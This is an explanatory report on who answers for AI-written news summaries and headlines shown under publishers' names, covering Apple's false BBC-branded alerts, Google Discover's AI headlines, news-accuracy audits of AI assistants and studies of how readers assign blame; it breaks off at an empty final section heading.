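# Who answers for AI text displayed under another party's brand

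## What happens when a platform's AI writes under another party's name

Phones, search engines and news feeds now show a good deal of text that nobody at the credited publisher wrote. A company such as Apple or Google feeds a publisher's article, headline or alert to a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text) and shows the model's version beside the publisher's name, logo or app icon. The new text is usually shorter and roughly right. When it is wrong, it is hard to say who should answer for it, because the company's model wrote it, the publisher appears to have issued it, and it may be about someone who had no dealings with either.

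The best-known case began in late 2024 with a feature on the iPhone.

### Apple and the BBC

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its recent phones, tablets and computers. One of them, notification summaries, condenses the alerts from a single app into one line. In the first version, that line appeared under the app's icon. The only mark Apple added was a small symbol made of an arrow and two lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*.

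Apple's AI notification summaries reached the United Kingdom in the second week of December 2024. Within days, some iPhone owners saw a summary under the BBC News icon that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, was alive and in custody, and the BBC had not reported that he shot himself. The summary also had items on Syria and South Korea, which the BBC found accurate, and this probably made the false one easier to believe.

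The BBC announced on December 13 that it had complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to AFP's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification*. There had been at least one earlier error of the same type. On November 21 a journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, drew attention to a screenshot of a summary of three New York Times alerts that included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. The BBC could not verify the screenshot, and the Times would not comment on it. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organization, then urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

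On January 3, 2025, Apple's AI produced two more false alerts under the BBC's name. Users of the BBC News app read that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had so far won only his semi-final. Hours later, some users of the BBC Sport app saw "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had made no such announcement. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the line seems to have come from a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is gay.

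Apple gave its first substantive answer on January 6, more than three weeks after the complaint. In a statement that Cult of Mac printed in full, the company described the features as a beta, promised a software update that would "further clarify" when Apple Intelligence had written the text on the screen, and asked users to report unexpected summaries. It did not promise to make the summaries more accurate. The BBC had objected that some of them were plainly wrong, so the statement drew more criticism. The following week, a summary of Washington Post alerts included "Pete Hegseth fired", according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. Hegseth was then the nominee for secretary of defense.

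On January 16 (the date given in Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors*, 2025), Apple switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps, beginning with test versions of its next software. It kept them for other apps and put them in italics. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that RSF's Vincent Berthier wanted the news summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. It also quotes Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center for AI, who said that companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never make things up, short of human oversight. If Bright is right, RSF was asking for either an editor or a permanent ban, since nobody can check by hand a summary that a phone writes for one owner.

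Apple restored AI news summaries even though they could still contain errors. They returned on July 22, 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system, and reached the general public that September. The BBC had asked Apple not to bring them back, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*. This time owners could turn summaries on or off separately for news apps, and they could report a bad summary. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes the text as italicized, above a notice reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Anyone who turned on news summaries also saw a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider observed that no other category of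 app carried a warning.

It is harder to establish whether the summaries got better. During the test period, heise online reported one that compressed five items into "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". Each part was true, but the summary made little sense as a whole. A month after the public release, a reviewer in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* could find no reports of new controversies. He had gone from about one wrong summary a week, across all his apps, to none that he could recall. This is one person's recollection, but the lack of viral screenshots is some evidence of improvement, since they had spread quickly the winter before.

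A controlled test points the other way but measures something different. In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics ran 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios through the model that Apple installs on its devices. In 15% of them, the model invented an association that the original text did not support, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, about a third the size, did this in 6% of the same cases, so the errors are not simply the result of using a model small enough to fit on a phone. The Nadal summary was a related mistake, since it attached one man's news to another man. But the 15% figure is weak evidence of how often news alerts go wrong. As AppleInsider pointed out, the researchers made their inputs vague and submitted them through developer tools, and a headline writer normally tries to be clear about who did what.

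Nobody outside Apple knows the real error rate, and Apple may not know it either. The company has not disclosed how many reports users have filed, and AppleInsider noted that, for privacy reasons, Apple does not actively monitor what appears on people's screens.

The summaries are still there. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 explains how owners choose which apps to summarize, and in August 2026 Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, wrote that the red warning was still in place too. Meanwhile the relationship between Apple and the BBC has changed. On November 30, 2026 Apple announced commercial partnerships with news publishers, whose reporting will feed the answers of Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant. The BBC is one of them, alongside the Associated Press, CNN, the Guardian and the Washington Post, according to iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships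 include AP and BBC* (2026). The answers link to the reporting they use. Apple says the deals will make Siri AI more accurate but, as iMore remarked, has published no comparison to show it. (In the European Union, Siri AI is not yet available on iPhones, iPads or Apple's watches.)

### Who is involved, and who gets hurt

These disputes tend to involve four parties. The platform is the company whose AI writes the text and whose product displays it, here Apple. The named source is the party whose name, logo or icon appears with the text, here the BBC. The person described is whoever the text is about, here Mangione, Littler or Nadal, though in other cases it is a company. The reader could have opened the stack of alerts and checked the originals, but had little reason to, because the feature is meant to save people from doing that.

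The named source is usually a publisher, but it can be a private person. Apple's software also summarizes private messages, and heise online mentions a summary that turned a chat about a difficult hike into a "suicide". The false news appeared to come from a friend or relative.

A false summary can harm the person it describes, by changing what people believe about them, and separately harm the source it names, by changing what people believe about its work. Nadal's case is the clearest BBC example of harm to the person described, because the false statement concerned his private life and carried the authority of a national broadcaster. Berthier called false information attributed to an outlet "a blow to the outlet's credibility", and the BBC made a similar point in its complaints, insisting that audiences must be able to trust whatever appears "in our name".

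A false summary can harm the outlet whose name it carries without much harming the person it describes. The summary that reported Littler as champion some hours before the final did him little harm, but it made the BBC look as if it could not tell a semi-final from a final. When a platform shows a false statement about someone with no outlet's name near it, only the person described has grounds to complain. The two injuries also need different remedies. A clear notice that Apple wrote the text partly repairs the BBC's position, since a careful reader will then blame Apple. It does much less for Nadal, because a reader may well believe the news whoever summarized it. Apple's promise of January 6 therefore addressed part of the BBC's complaint and almost none of what Nadal could have complained about.

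Apple acted under pressure from news organizations and press groups. Outlets have a stake in every alert that carries their name, and they have press offices. A person described in an alert usually has only one false sentence to object to, and may never learn that it appeared.

### Where the outlet's name sits

Notification summaries are only one of the ways in which AI text and a publisher's name end up together. Four displays are worth keeping apart:

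- A replaced headline above the outlet's name. The platform keeps the publisher's article and link but puts its own headline on top, as Google has done in Discover, its news feed for phones.
- A summary under the outlet's icon. This is the BBC case: the original alerts still exist, one tap away, and the platform's text stands in front of them.
- A combined answer that cites outlets. The platform writes a reply in its own product, drawing on several publishers, and names or links to them as its sources. Siri AI's news answers are of this kind, and so are Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results.
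- Invented text attributed to an outlet. The model credits a publisher with something it never published. In 2023 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had attributed to one of its journalists an article that the paper had never run.

The replaced headline and the icon summary put the outlet's name where readers expect an author's, so readers naturally assume that the BBC wrote the text. In a combined answer, the name works more like a footnote, and readers naturally assume that Google or Apple wrote the text and relied on the BBC. A false combined answer can still damage the outlet by suggesting that its reporting supports the error, but readers can at least see that the platform wrote it. The notice that Apple added in iOS 26 makes the icon summary somewhat more like a combined answer, although the outlet's icon remains.

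The displays also differ in whether there is an original to compare. With a rewritten headline, anyone who opens the article can see the original, so the outlet can quickly prove the discrepancy. If the whole article is invented, the outlet has to show that it never published such a piece, which means searching its archive and persuading readers who may suspect it of quietly deleting the article. But an invented article doesn't distort anyone's work, so the publisher can only complain about the use of its name.

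Real products can mix these cases. The text under an outlet's icon may contain one fair summary and one claim that no alert supports, as the Mangione summary perhaps did. A combined answer may cite an outlet correctly for one point and attribute a made-up quotation to it elsewhere.

### What it means to answer for a text

Answering for a false text can mean paying for it, obeying an order to stop, correcting it, or losing readers' trust. In ordinary publishing, all of these burdens fall on the same party. A newspaper that prints a falsehood, for example, may have to pay damages, runs the correction, and loses some standing with its readers. With the Apple summaries, these burdens did not all fall on the same party.

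Apple withdrew the feature under public pressure, without a court order, 34 days after the BBC announced its complaint, and decided for itself when to bring it back and with what warnings. Later, while the Siri AI deals were still under negotiation, Apple was proposing to pay publishers each time it used their content, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026). Such a fee pays for the use of reporting, but it does not by itself settle who pays when an answer misstates that reporting, and the person described receives none of it.

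Correcting the error was close to impossible. A broadcaster that sends a false alert can send a correction to the same people, but the BBC had not sent this one. Most summaries were probably unique, since each phone combined whatever alerts its owner had received. The BBC therefore had no list of who had seen the Mangione line, and Apple, which does not monitor screens, was unlikely to have one either. Apple could only change the software for the future. The BBC also could not protect itself in advance, because in January 2025 app makers had no way to keep their alerts out of the feature. TidBITS (2025) pointed this out when it objected to Apple putting words in other people's mouths.

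The BBC bore at least part of the loss of trust, even though it had not written the summary. Apple lost some trust too. Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy in London, told the BBC that the mistake looked embarrassing and the product half-baked. But a summary feature is a small part of what Apple's phone customers pay for, while the BBC depends on people believing its alerts. Surveys suggest that some readers blame the outlet as well as the AI company. A court can order a platform to pay or to stop, but it cannot shift the loss of trust to the platform, because a reader who has decided that the BBC gets things wrong may never hear of the judgment.

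## How the text is made and displayed, and where errors enter

Google's AI writes headlines for Discover, which shows articles and videos on phones to people who have not searched for anything. Outsiders can study these headlines more easily than Apple's summaries because journalists have, since late 2025, published many of the AI headlines next to the ones their outlets wrote.

Before an article appears in the feed under an AI headline, Google collects it, groups it with others, has a language model write a headline and summary for the group, attaches an outlet's name and picture, and puts a notice about AI somewhere on the card. The outlet has some influence over the first step and very little over the rest.

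### From article to card

Any page that Google has indexed (added to its search database) automatically qualifies for Discover if it complies with the feed's content policies, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Discover*. The outlet writes the headline and text and can suggest a picture. Google then decides what to show each person, based mainly on what they have searched for, watched and followed. Outlets have a strong reason to accept this arrangement. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported in 2025 that two-thirds of the Google traffic to leading British and American publishers came through Discover (cited in Ponsford, 2026, *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover*).

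Google's software also decides which articles cover the same story. Google calls such a group a "trending topic", and an outlet has no say in which group its article joins. The grouping can be crude. In June 2026 Nicola Agius, who directs search and Discover strategy at the British publisher Reach, told a panel about a card that grouped 14 outlets' stories about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. One was about her outfit, another about a dig at Ben Affleck, and another about her relationship with her daughter. Agius said Google's summary did not fit all of them (Tobitt, 2026, *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*). A better language model would not have helped much, because the mistake was in the grouping, which happened before the model wrote anything.

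The model then writes a headline and a short overview for the group, without input from the people who wrote the stories (Android Authority, *Does this headline even matter?*, 2026). Google also sets the length of the headlines, which affects their quality. In December 2025 they were about four words long, and the feed filled with lines like "AI tag debate heats". A month later Google had relaxed the limit, and Hollister (2026), in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, saw fewer egregious ones. Hollister is an editor at The Verge, a technology news site whose own headlines Google had replaced. Jim Fisher, a PCMag writer whose story received a false headline, told him that Google didn't need to write anything, since it could use the original headline or the summaries that outlets already supply to search engines.

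The outlet's name and picture go on next. An ordinary Discover card carries one outlet's icon and name, with a "Follow" button in the corner. A trending topic card has up to three icons and a line such as "Android Authority +11", has no "Follow" button, and otherwise looks much the same. Its large picture comes from whichever outlet Google lists first. What a reader gets depends on where they tap:

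- The headline opens Google's AI summary.
- The line with the outlet's name opens a list of the articles, with their real headlines.
- The picture opens the first outlet's article.

A reader who taps the picture goes from Google's headline to, say, PCMag's page, and will probably assume that PCMag wrote both. The outlet that Google lists first is the most exposed to this mistake, since the others in the group may appear as little more than a count.

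The notice comes last. In January 2026, Google Discover showed the words "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" only after a reader pressed "See more" in the summary, according to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*. Someone who reads the headline and scrolls on, or who taps the picture, never sees the notice. Apple, by contrast, now puts its notice directly under the summary.

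An outlet can't easily find out what Google has put on a card. Google's Discover traffic report gives site owners the number of times their pages appeared, the number of clicks and the click-through rate, but not the headline readers saw. Since each person's feed is different, the outlet's own staff may never come across the card. Most of the known cases came to light because journalists happened to see them on their phones. Google does let an outlet report mistakes in another piece of automatic text, the description of the outlet that may accompany a card, according to Google's *Discover feed source overview*.

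### From experiment to feature

Google introduced AI summaries in Discover in the United States in July 2025, starting with trending lifestyle topics such as sports and entertainment, according to Engadget's *Google adds AI-generated summaries to Discover*. The AI headlines drew attention that December, when The Verge found them above its own stories and its competitors'. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) and The Decoder both showed several beside the original headlines. The table adds the PCMag case from January.

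| What the outlet published | Google's headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica on Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer: "don't expect it to be priced like" a console | "Steam Machine price revealed" | The article gave no price |
| 9to5Google: "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | Advice not to expect a gain became a false claim of harm |
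| A report that one AMD graphics card outsold a whole Nvidia series at a German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | One shop's sales became a general ranking |
| PC Gamer on a trick in the video game Baldur's Gate 3 that creates an army of unkillable children | "BG3 players exploit children" | The headline no longer makes clear that the children are fictional |
| PCMag on US restrictions on foreign drones, explaining that the ban still stood | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | The article reported the opposite |

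The Decoder noted that Google's rules for Discover reject clickbait, and the Steam Machine headline is a fairly clear example of it. Google told The Verge in December that the screenshots showed a small user interface experiment "for a subset of Discover users" and that the new design changed where "existing headlines" appeared. This seems to conflict with the examples, because Ars Technica had never used the headline that readers saw above its story.

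In January 2026 Google stopped calling the headlines an experiment. It described a feature for exploring topics that several sites cover, and said the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". Google also said the headline "reflects information across a range of sites" and so does not rewrite any one outlet's headline. The company declined The Verge's request for an interview.

Google has a point about how its software produces the headline, and even Android Authority, which strongly dislikes the feature, accepts that Google is not strictly replacing individual publishers' titles. But readers see only the card, which shows one outlet's picture and links to that outlet's article. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) adds that these headlines often link to just one story. User satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy, since a reader who believes a false headline has no reason to be dissatisfied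 with it.

The drone headline probably shows that grouping stories can cause errors by itself. The US Commerce Department had dropped a proposal to restrict imports of drones from the Chinese maker DJI and others because another agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had already acted against them. PCMag explained this and warned readers that some other reports had misleading headlines. If Google's model also drew on those reports, which seems likely for a headline made from several stories, Google displayed other outlets' mistake above PCMag's accurate story.

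The feature has since spread. Ponsford reports that Marfeel, a web traffic analysis company, estimated in January 2026 that AI summaries made up 51% of the Discover feed in the United States, Brazil and Mexico. Many of them promote videos on YouTube, which Google owns. In the United States, 77% of the resulting clicks went to YouTube instead of to the publishers whose work the summaries used. British users began to see the summaries in June. After Agius complained that only the link to the lead outlet worked, Google replied that readers could open the whole list from the cluster of stories at the bottom.

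In September 2026 Google began testing a button called "Dive deeper", which opens a page with a short AI summary of the topic instead of the outlet's article or video. The test began with videos, and in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*, Sharma (2026) expects other types of content to follow within weeks. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* that by October Google was advertising jobs on teams that generate AI content for Discover. A "Dive deeper" page is closer to a combined answer than to a replaced headline, but its readers are less likely to reach the original and notice a mistake.

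*Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google now tells outlets to check their AI-written titles by hand before publishing. Google seems to do less than this itself. Hollister's main complaint about Discover was that Google publishes its headlines without competent fact-checking.

### The test in Search

Google automatically chooses the title it shows for a page in search results from several sources, and site owners can only indicate a preference, according to its *Influencing your title links in search results*. Google has never promised to show a page's own title, but Google (2021) reported using the title written into the page's code around 87% of the time, up from around 80% a month earlier. Someone at the outlet has normally written that title, often especially for search engines, so it may differ from the article's headline.

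In March 2026 The Verge reported that some of its stories were appearing in search results under titles its staff had not written. Google confirmed a "small" experiment using generative AI on the titles of news stories and other web pages. 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI* gives two examples. "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". A reviewer's story that a "cheat on everything" AI tool had not helped him cheat on anything became "'Cheat on everything' AI tool".

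Google said it wanted titles to match people's searches better and encourage them to visit websites. It added that a product based on the test would not use a generative model. Search Engine Journal noted that Google did not explain what would replace the model. Google had not approved a wider release.

A system that picks phrases from the page instead of generating text would not invent a price for the Steam Machine, but it could still mislead. "Cheat on everything" is an exact phrase from The Verge's headline, and by itself it reads like an advertisement for a product that the reviewer had found useless. Google also can't defend Search titles as it defends Discover's, because a search result normally leads to one page on one site, so there is no range of sites for the title to reflect.

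### Kinds of error

The most common error in the published examples is a lost qualification, where the short version drops a "but", "not" or "so far" from the original. This is largely because four words leave little room for a condition, but longer versions can lose one too. In January, 9to5Google reported that the navigation app Waze was telling users about "new" features that its makers had announced almost two years before. Google's headline left out this detail, which was the reason for the story.

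Merged stories come from the grouping step or from a model that mixes up the articles it receives. On January 20, 2026, Discover announced new glasses-free 3D technology from a company called Leia but linked to a TechRadar article about another company, Visual Semiconductor. Hollister suspects that Google confused the TechRadar article with a CNET story. Another card put a headline about a graphics chip maker above a story about a memory chip maker. In these cases the linked article does not support the headline at all, so the outlet looks careless or worse.

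Errors of timing are harder to notice, because the statement was once true. On January 11, 2026, Google's AI wrote "ASUS ROG Ally X arrives" about a handheld games device that had come out in 2024. The feed's design may be part of the cause. Since 2018, according to Rijo, Discover has deliberately shown older articles that match a person's interests. A new headline in the present tense on an old story can easily mislead readers. Apple's alert about Luke Littler had the opposite fault, reporting a victory that had not yet happened.

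A text can also attach a true statement to the wrong person, as Apple's did with Rafael Nadal, or make an accusation that the source never made. 9to5Google found a Tom's Hardware story under the headline "Free GPU & Amazon Scams". The story was about someone who canceled a graphics card order and received the card anyway, and it did not mention a scam by Amazon or anyone else. These errors matter most for whoever the text describes, in this case Amazon.

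Altered quotations are more of a problem in longer AI answers, which have room to quote. When Radio France asked Google's assistant, Gemini, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer quoted a Radio France program but changed the tense and added "no, no" at the end. The answer did not identify the program as satire, and its link led to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper. A reader could have discovered the changed wording only by finding the broadcast or its transcript.

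### How often assistants get the news wrong

Screenshots cannot show how often Discover's headlines are wrong, because people rarely post the accurate ones. The best large studies tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news, not Discover's headlines.

The BBC ran the first of these tests in December 2024, the month of the Mangione alert. It put news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. The assistants frequently distorted BBC reporting when they used it as a source (Elliott, 2025, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*).

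The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then organized a much larger round with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the four assistants. They chose questions that audiences had asked, and each prompt told the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 of the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

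Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers, and some issue, however small, in 81%. Poor sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other assistants, and most of the difference came from sourcing. Leaving sourcing aside, the assistants did worst on fast-moving or complicated stories. Journalists marked down 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

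The assistants were improving at the time. In the BBC's results, which allow a direct comparison, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The broadcasters' own journalists rated the answers and may have been strict about the use of their own material, but their employers' interest doesn't account for errors such as a changed quotation or a link to the wrong newspaper.

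The 45% describes assistants' answers and shouldn't be read as an error rate for Google's headlines or Apple's alerts. A headline model already has the articles, while an assistant has to find its sources before it can write, so complete inventions should be rarer in headlines. But the headline model has far fewer words to work with, so it should lose more qualifications. The 31% for sourcing is the closest comparison, because the raters asked whether the cited source supported the claim, and "Steam Machine price revealed" would have failed that test. However, the 31% also includes answers that named no source, and a Discover card always names one. The figures are also old, since models have improved a great deal since the spring of 2025.

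There does not seem to have been a third round. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October figures at a United Nations event in Geneva (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Others have begun testing chatbots separately. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a benchmark with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report on chatbots' misplaced confidence. The three audits covered in Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) suggest that chatbots can now get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment. If models that write headlines improve in the same way, they will probably still drop qualifications after their other errors become rare. A dropped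 qualification is also harder for an outlet to prove than an invented price.

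## Whom readers hold responsible

Someone who learns that an alert under the BBC's icon was false can blame Apple, the BBC, both or nobody. The main evidence on how people assign blame is a survey of 2,000 UK adults that the polling company Ipsos ran for the BBC in May 2025. The BBC published it that October, at the same time as the EBU's study of AI assistants.

### What the survey asked

*AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) quotes most of the results. The 42% in the last row comes from the foreword to the EBU report.

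| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI providers should make sure that AI answers are accurate and of good quality | 36% |
| The government or regulators should make the rules and enforce them | 31% |
| News providers should answer for anything that carries their name, even if an AI summary caused the error | 23% |
| The news source is responsible for errors in AI-generated news (people who "instinctively agree") | 35% |
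| They would trust a news source less after an AI summary of its news got something wrong | 42% |

Judging by the wording, the 23% and the 35% come from different questions, though both look like the share of people who blame the outlet. The 23% is from a list that divides the work between AI companies, regulators and outlets. The three shares in that list add up to 90%, so people probably had to pick one answer. If so, someone who thought Apple and the BBC were both at fault would most likely have ended up in the 36%, and 23% is a low estimate of how many people put some responsibility on the outlet.

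The 35% is the share who agreed with a single statement. Agreeing is easier than choosing because respondents can do it without absolving the AI company, and people in surveys tend to agree with the statements they are given. The phrase "AI-generated news" may raise the number further, because some people will have pictured a newspaper that publishes articles by its own AI, in which case the newspaper plainly is responsible. The wording behind the 23% is less open to that reading. For something like the Mangione alert, the true share is probably between the two figures. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the BBC found people in every age group who held the cited source at least partly responsible.

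The BBC's 36% and 31% figures measure whom people want to prevent errors, not whom they blame, although the BBC introduced them by writing that people "don't just blame the AI assistant for the error". Someone can want a regulator to make rules without thinking the regulator is at fault for a false alert.

One reason readers blame an outlet for a sentence it didn't write may be that they trust the AI. According to the EBU foreword, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. A reader with that much trust who finds a mistake in a summary may well suspect the original article first.

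Ipsos ran another survey for the BBC at about the same time, and the two are easy to confuse. *Generative AI and Audiences* describes a 10-minute online questionnaire for 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75, plus six online workshops, in April and May 2025. Of those surveyed, 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, and Ipsos adds that people "still hold media brands directly responsible". However, much of the survey concerned what media companies do with AI themselves, such as cloning a presenter's voice or having AI write a script, so it is weak evidence about text that Apple or Google wrote.

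### From stated opinion to lost trust

The 42% should worry publishers most, but it probably overstates what would happen after a real error. People were predicting their own reactions, and many had little experience to go on. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, reports that use of AI chatbots for news grew from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year but did not change in the UK.

The question also assumed that the reader knew about the error. Someone who reads "Netanyahu arrested" on their own phone and never checks has no reason to think less of the New York Times. An outlet loses trust when readers learn that the summary was false, while the person described is harmed for as long as readers believe it. A quick, well-publicized correction, which someone like Nadal needs, can therefore increase the number of people who hold the error against the BBC.

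People's behavior toward AI tools also suggests that the damage is smaller than their stated distrust implies. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) covers how people's trust in AI, rather than in outlets, changed after they encountered its mistakes. Of roughly 200 people, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some of the 31% had never heard of such mistakes before the survey showed them one. Researchers quoted in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) found that people who get news from chatbots know the answers are imperfect and keep asking anyway. If people keep using a tool whose mistakes they know about, many will presumably keep reading the BBC after a mistake that wasn't the BBC's.

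The BBC also has an interest in the poll's result. In the foreword that contains the 42% figure, a BBC executive and an EBU executive ask for more control over how AI companies use publishers' content, and a high number helps the BBC's case. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) adds that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. A client usually has a say in a poll's questions and decides which answers to publicize, though this is no reason to think that Ipsos ran the poll badly.

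### What experiments have measured

An experiment could largely settle the matter. Researchers would show some people a false summary under a real outlet's icon and others an accurate one, tell them whether the summary they saw was accurate, and then ask how much they trust the outlet. Adding a notice like Apple's for half of each group would test whether the notice shifts the blame. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments test news with an AI label, usually from an outlet that supposedly used the AI itself, and they don't reveal an error.

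The most useful of these is *Or they could just not use it?* by Toff and Simon. They recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and fixed their analysis plan in advance. Each person read one of three AI-written articles, about the film "Barbie", a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, published under the name of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Some versions carried a notice that the outlet had used AI, some ended with links to the AI's source articles, some had both and some had neither.

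People who saw the AI notice rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 among those who did not. This is a small effect, about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). The two groups rated the article's accuracy almost the same, at 2.03 and 2.06.

The loss was largest among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work, a group that probably includes much of the BBC's audience. It mostly disappeared when the article listed its sources.

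It is hard to know how much of this would apply to a summary under the BBC's icon. Readers had never heard of Intelligent Press, so one notice was much of what they knew about it, while most British readers already have an opinion of the BBC. But Toff and Simon's articles contained no errors, and a plainly false alert should do more harm than a notice.

Other studies disagree about whether there is any effect. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for AI. Only ten concerned AI notices, and only three of those had a usable result for trust. Two found no effect and one found a mixed effect. But *AI disclosure dilemma*, from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, reports two experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the label "AI-generated" cut trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage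 points, whether the story was true or false. This is hard to reconcile with Toff and Simon's finding that accuracy ratings did not change.

The wording of the notice may explain some of the disagreement. Licenji and Hoxha found that readers were more likely to be skeptical when a notice implied full automation and gave no sign that a person was accountable. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The experimenters thought that readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the text. That assumption is correct for Discover headlines and Apple's summaries.

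### Whether a label moves the blame

Apple's notice names a company other than the BBC, but Google's notice in Discover mentions only "AI". A reader who sees it on a card with PCMag's picture could easily conclude that PCMag uses AI to write its headlines. The notice would then affect PCMag roughly as Toff and Simon's notice affected Intelligent Press, and Google would escape the blame.

Readers may assume that an outlet wrote the AI text shown beside its icon. This is a guess, but it fits what is known about how readers work out who wrote something. The University of Kansas's *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes an experiment in which 269 people read the same article about the safety of the sweetener aspartame under one of five bylines. According to PsyPost, some readers who saw the byline "staff writer", with no name, assumed that the outlet was hiding its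 use of AI. Others thought the writing was poor and put this down to AI, even when the byline credited a human. Readers seem to decide who wrote a text on very little evidence, and an outlet's icon is a much bigger clue than an unnamed staff writer.

Even readers who know that an outlet had no part in the text may not blame the company behind the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, cites an experiment with scenarios drawn from publicized AI failures. When the failure was a moral violation, participants saw more wrongdoing by the AI, but no more by the organization, programmers or users behind it. If readers blame only "the AI", that does Apple little harm. In another experiment cited there, however, participants held both developers and users of a machine responsible for the harm it caused, and expected developers to pay more.

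The same study discusses a model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for an accident depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. By that standard the BBC deserves no blame for that winter's alerts, because Apple gave it no way to keep its alerts out of the feature, but most readers can't be expected to know this. The study also cites the researcher Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an automated system takes more than a fair share of the blame. The BBC did not operate the feature, but its icon was the closest thing to the error that readers would recognize.

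A label does even less to stop people believing the text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Some readers were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Among those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far readers changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

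*Labeling AI-generated media online* found a larger effect on social media posts with AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This makes sense because an argument for a policy can be good whoever wrote it, while a picture is evidence only if the scene really happened. A false news alert is more like the picture, so a notice probably gives Nadal a little protection, though even a reduction of a quarter of a standard deviation would leave most of the belief in place.

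### Why it matters to the outlet and in court

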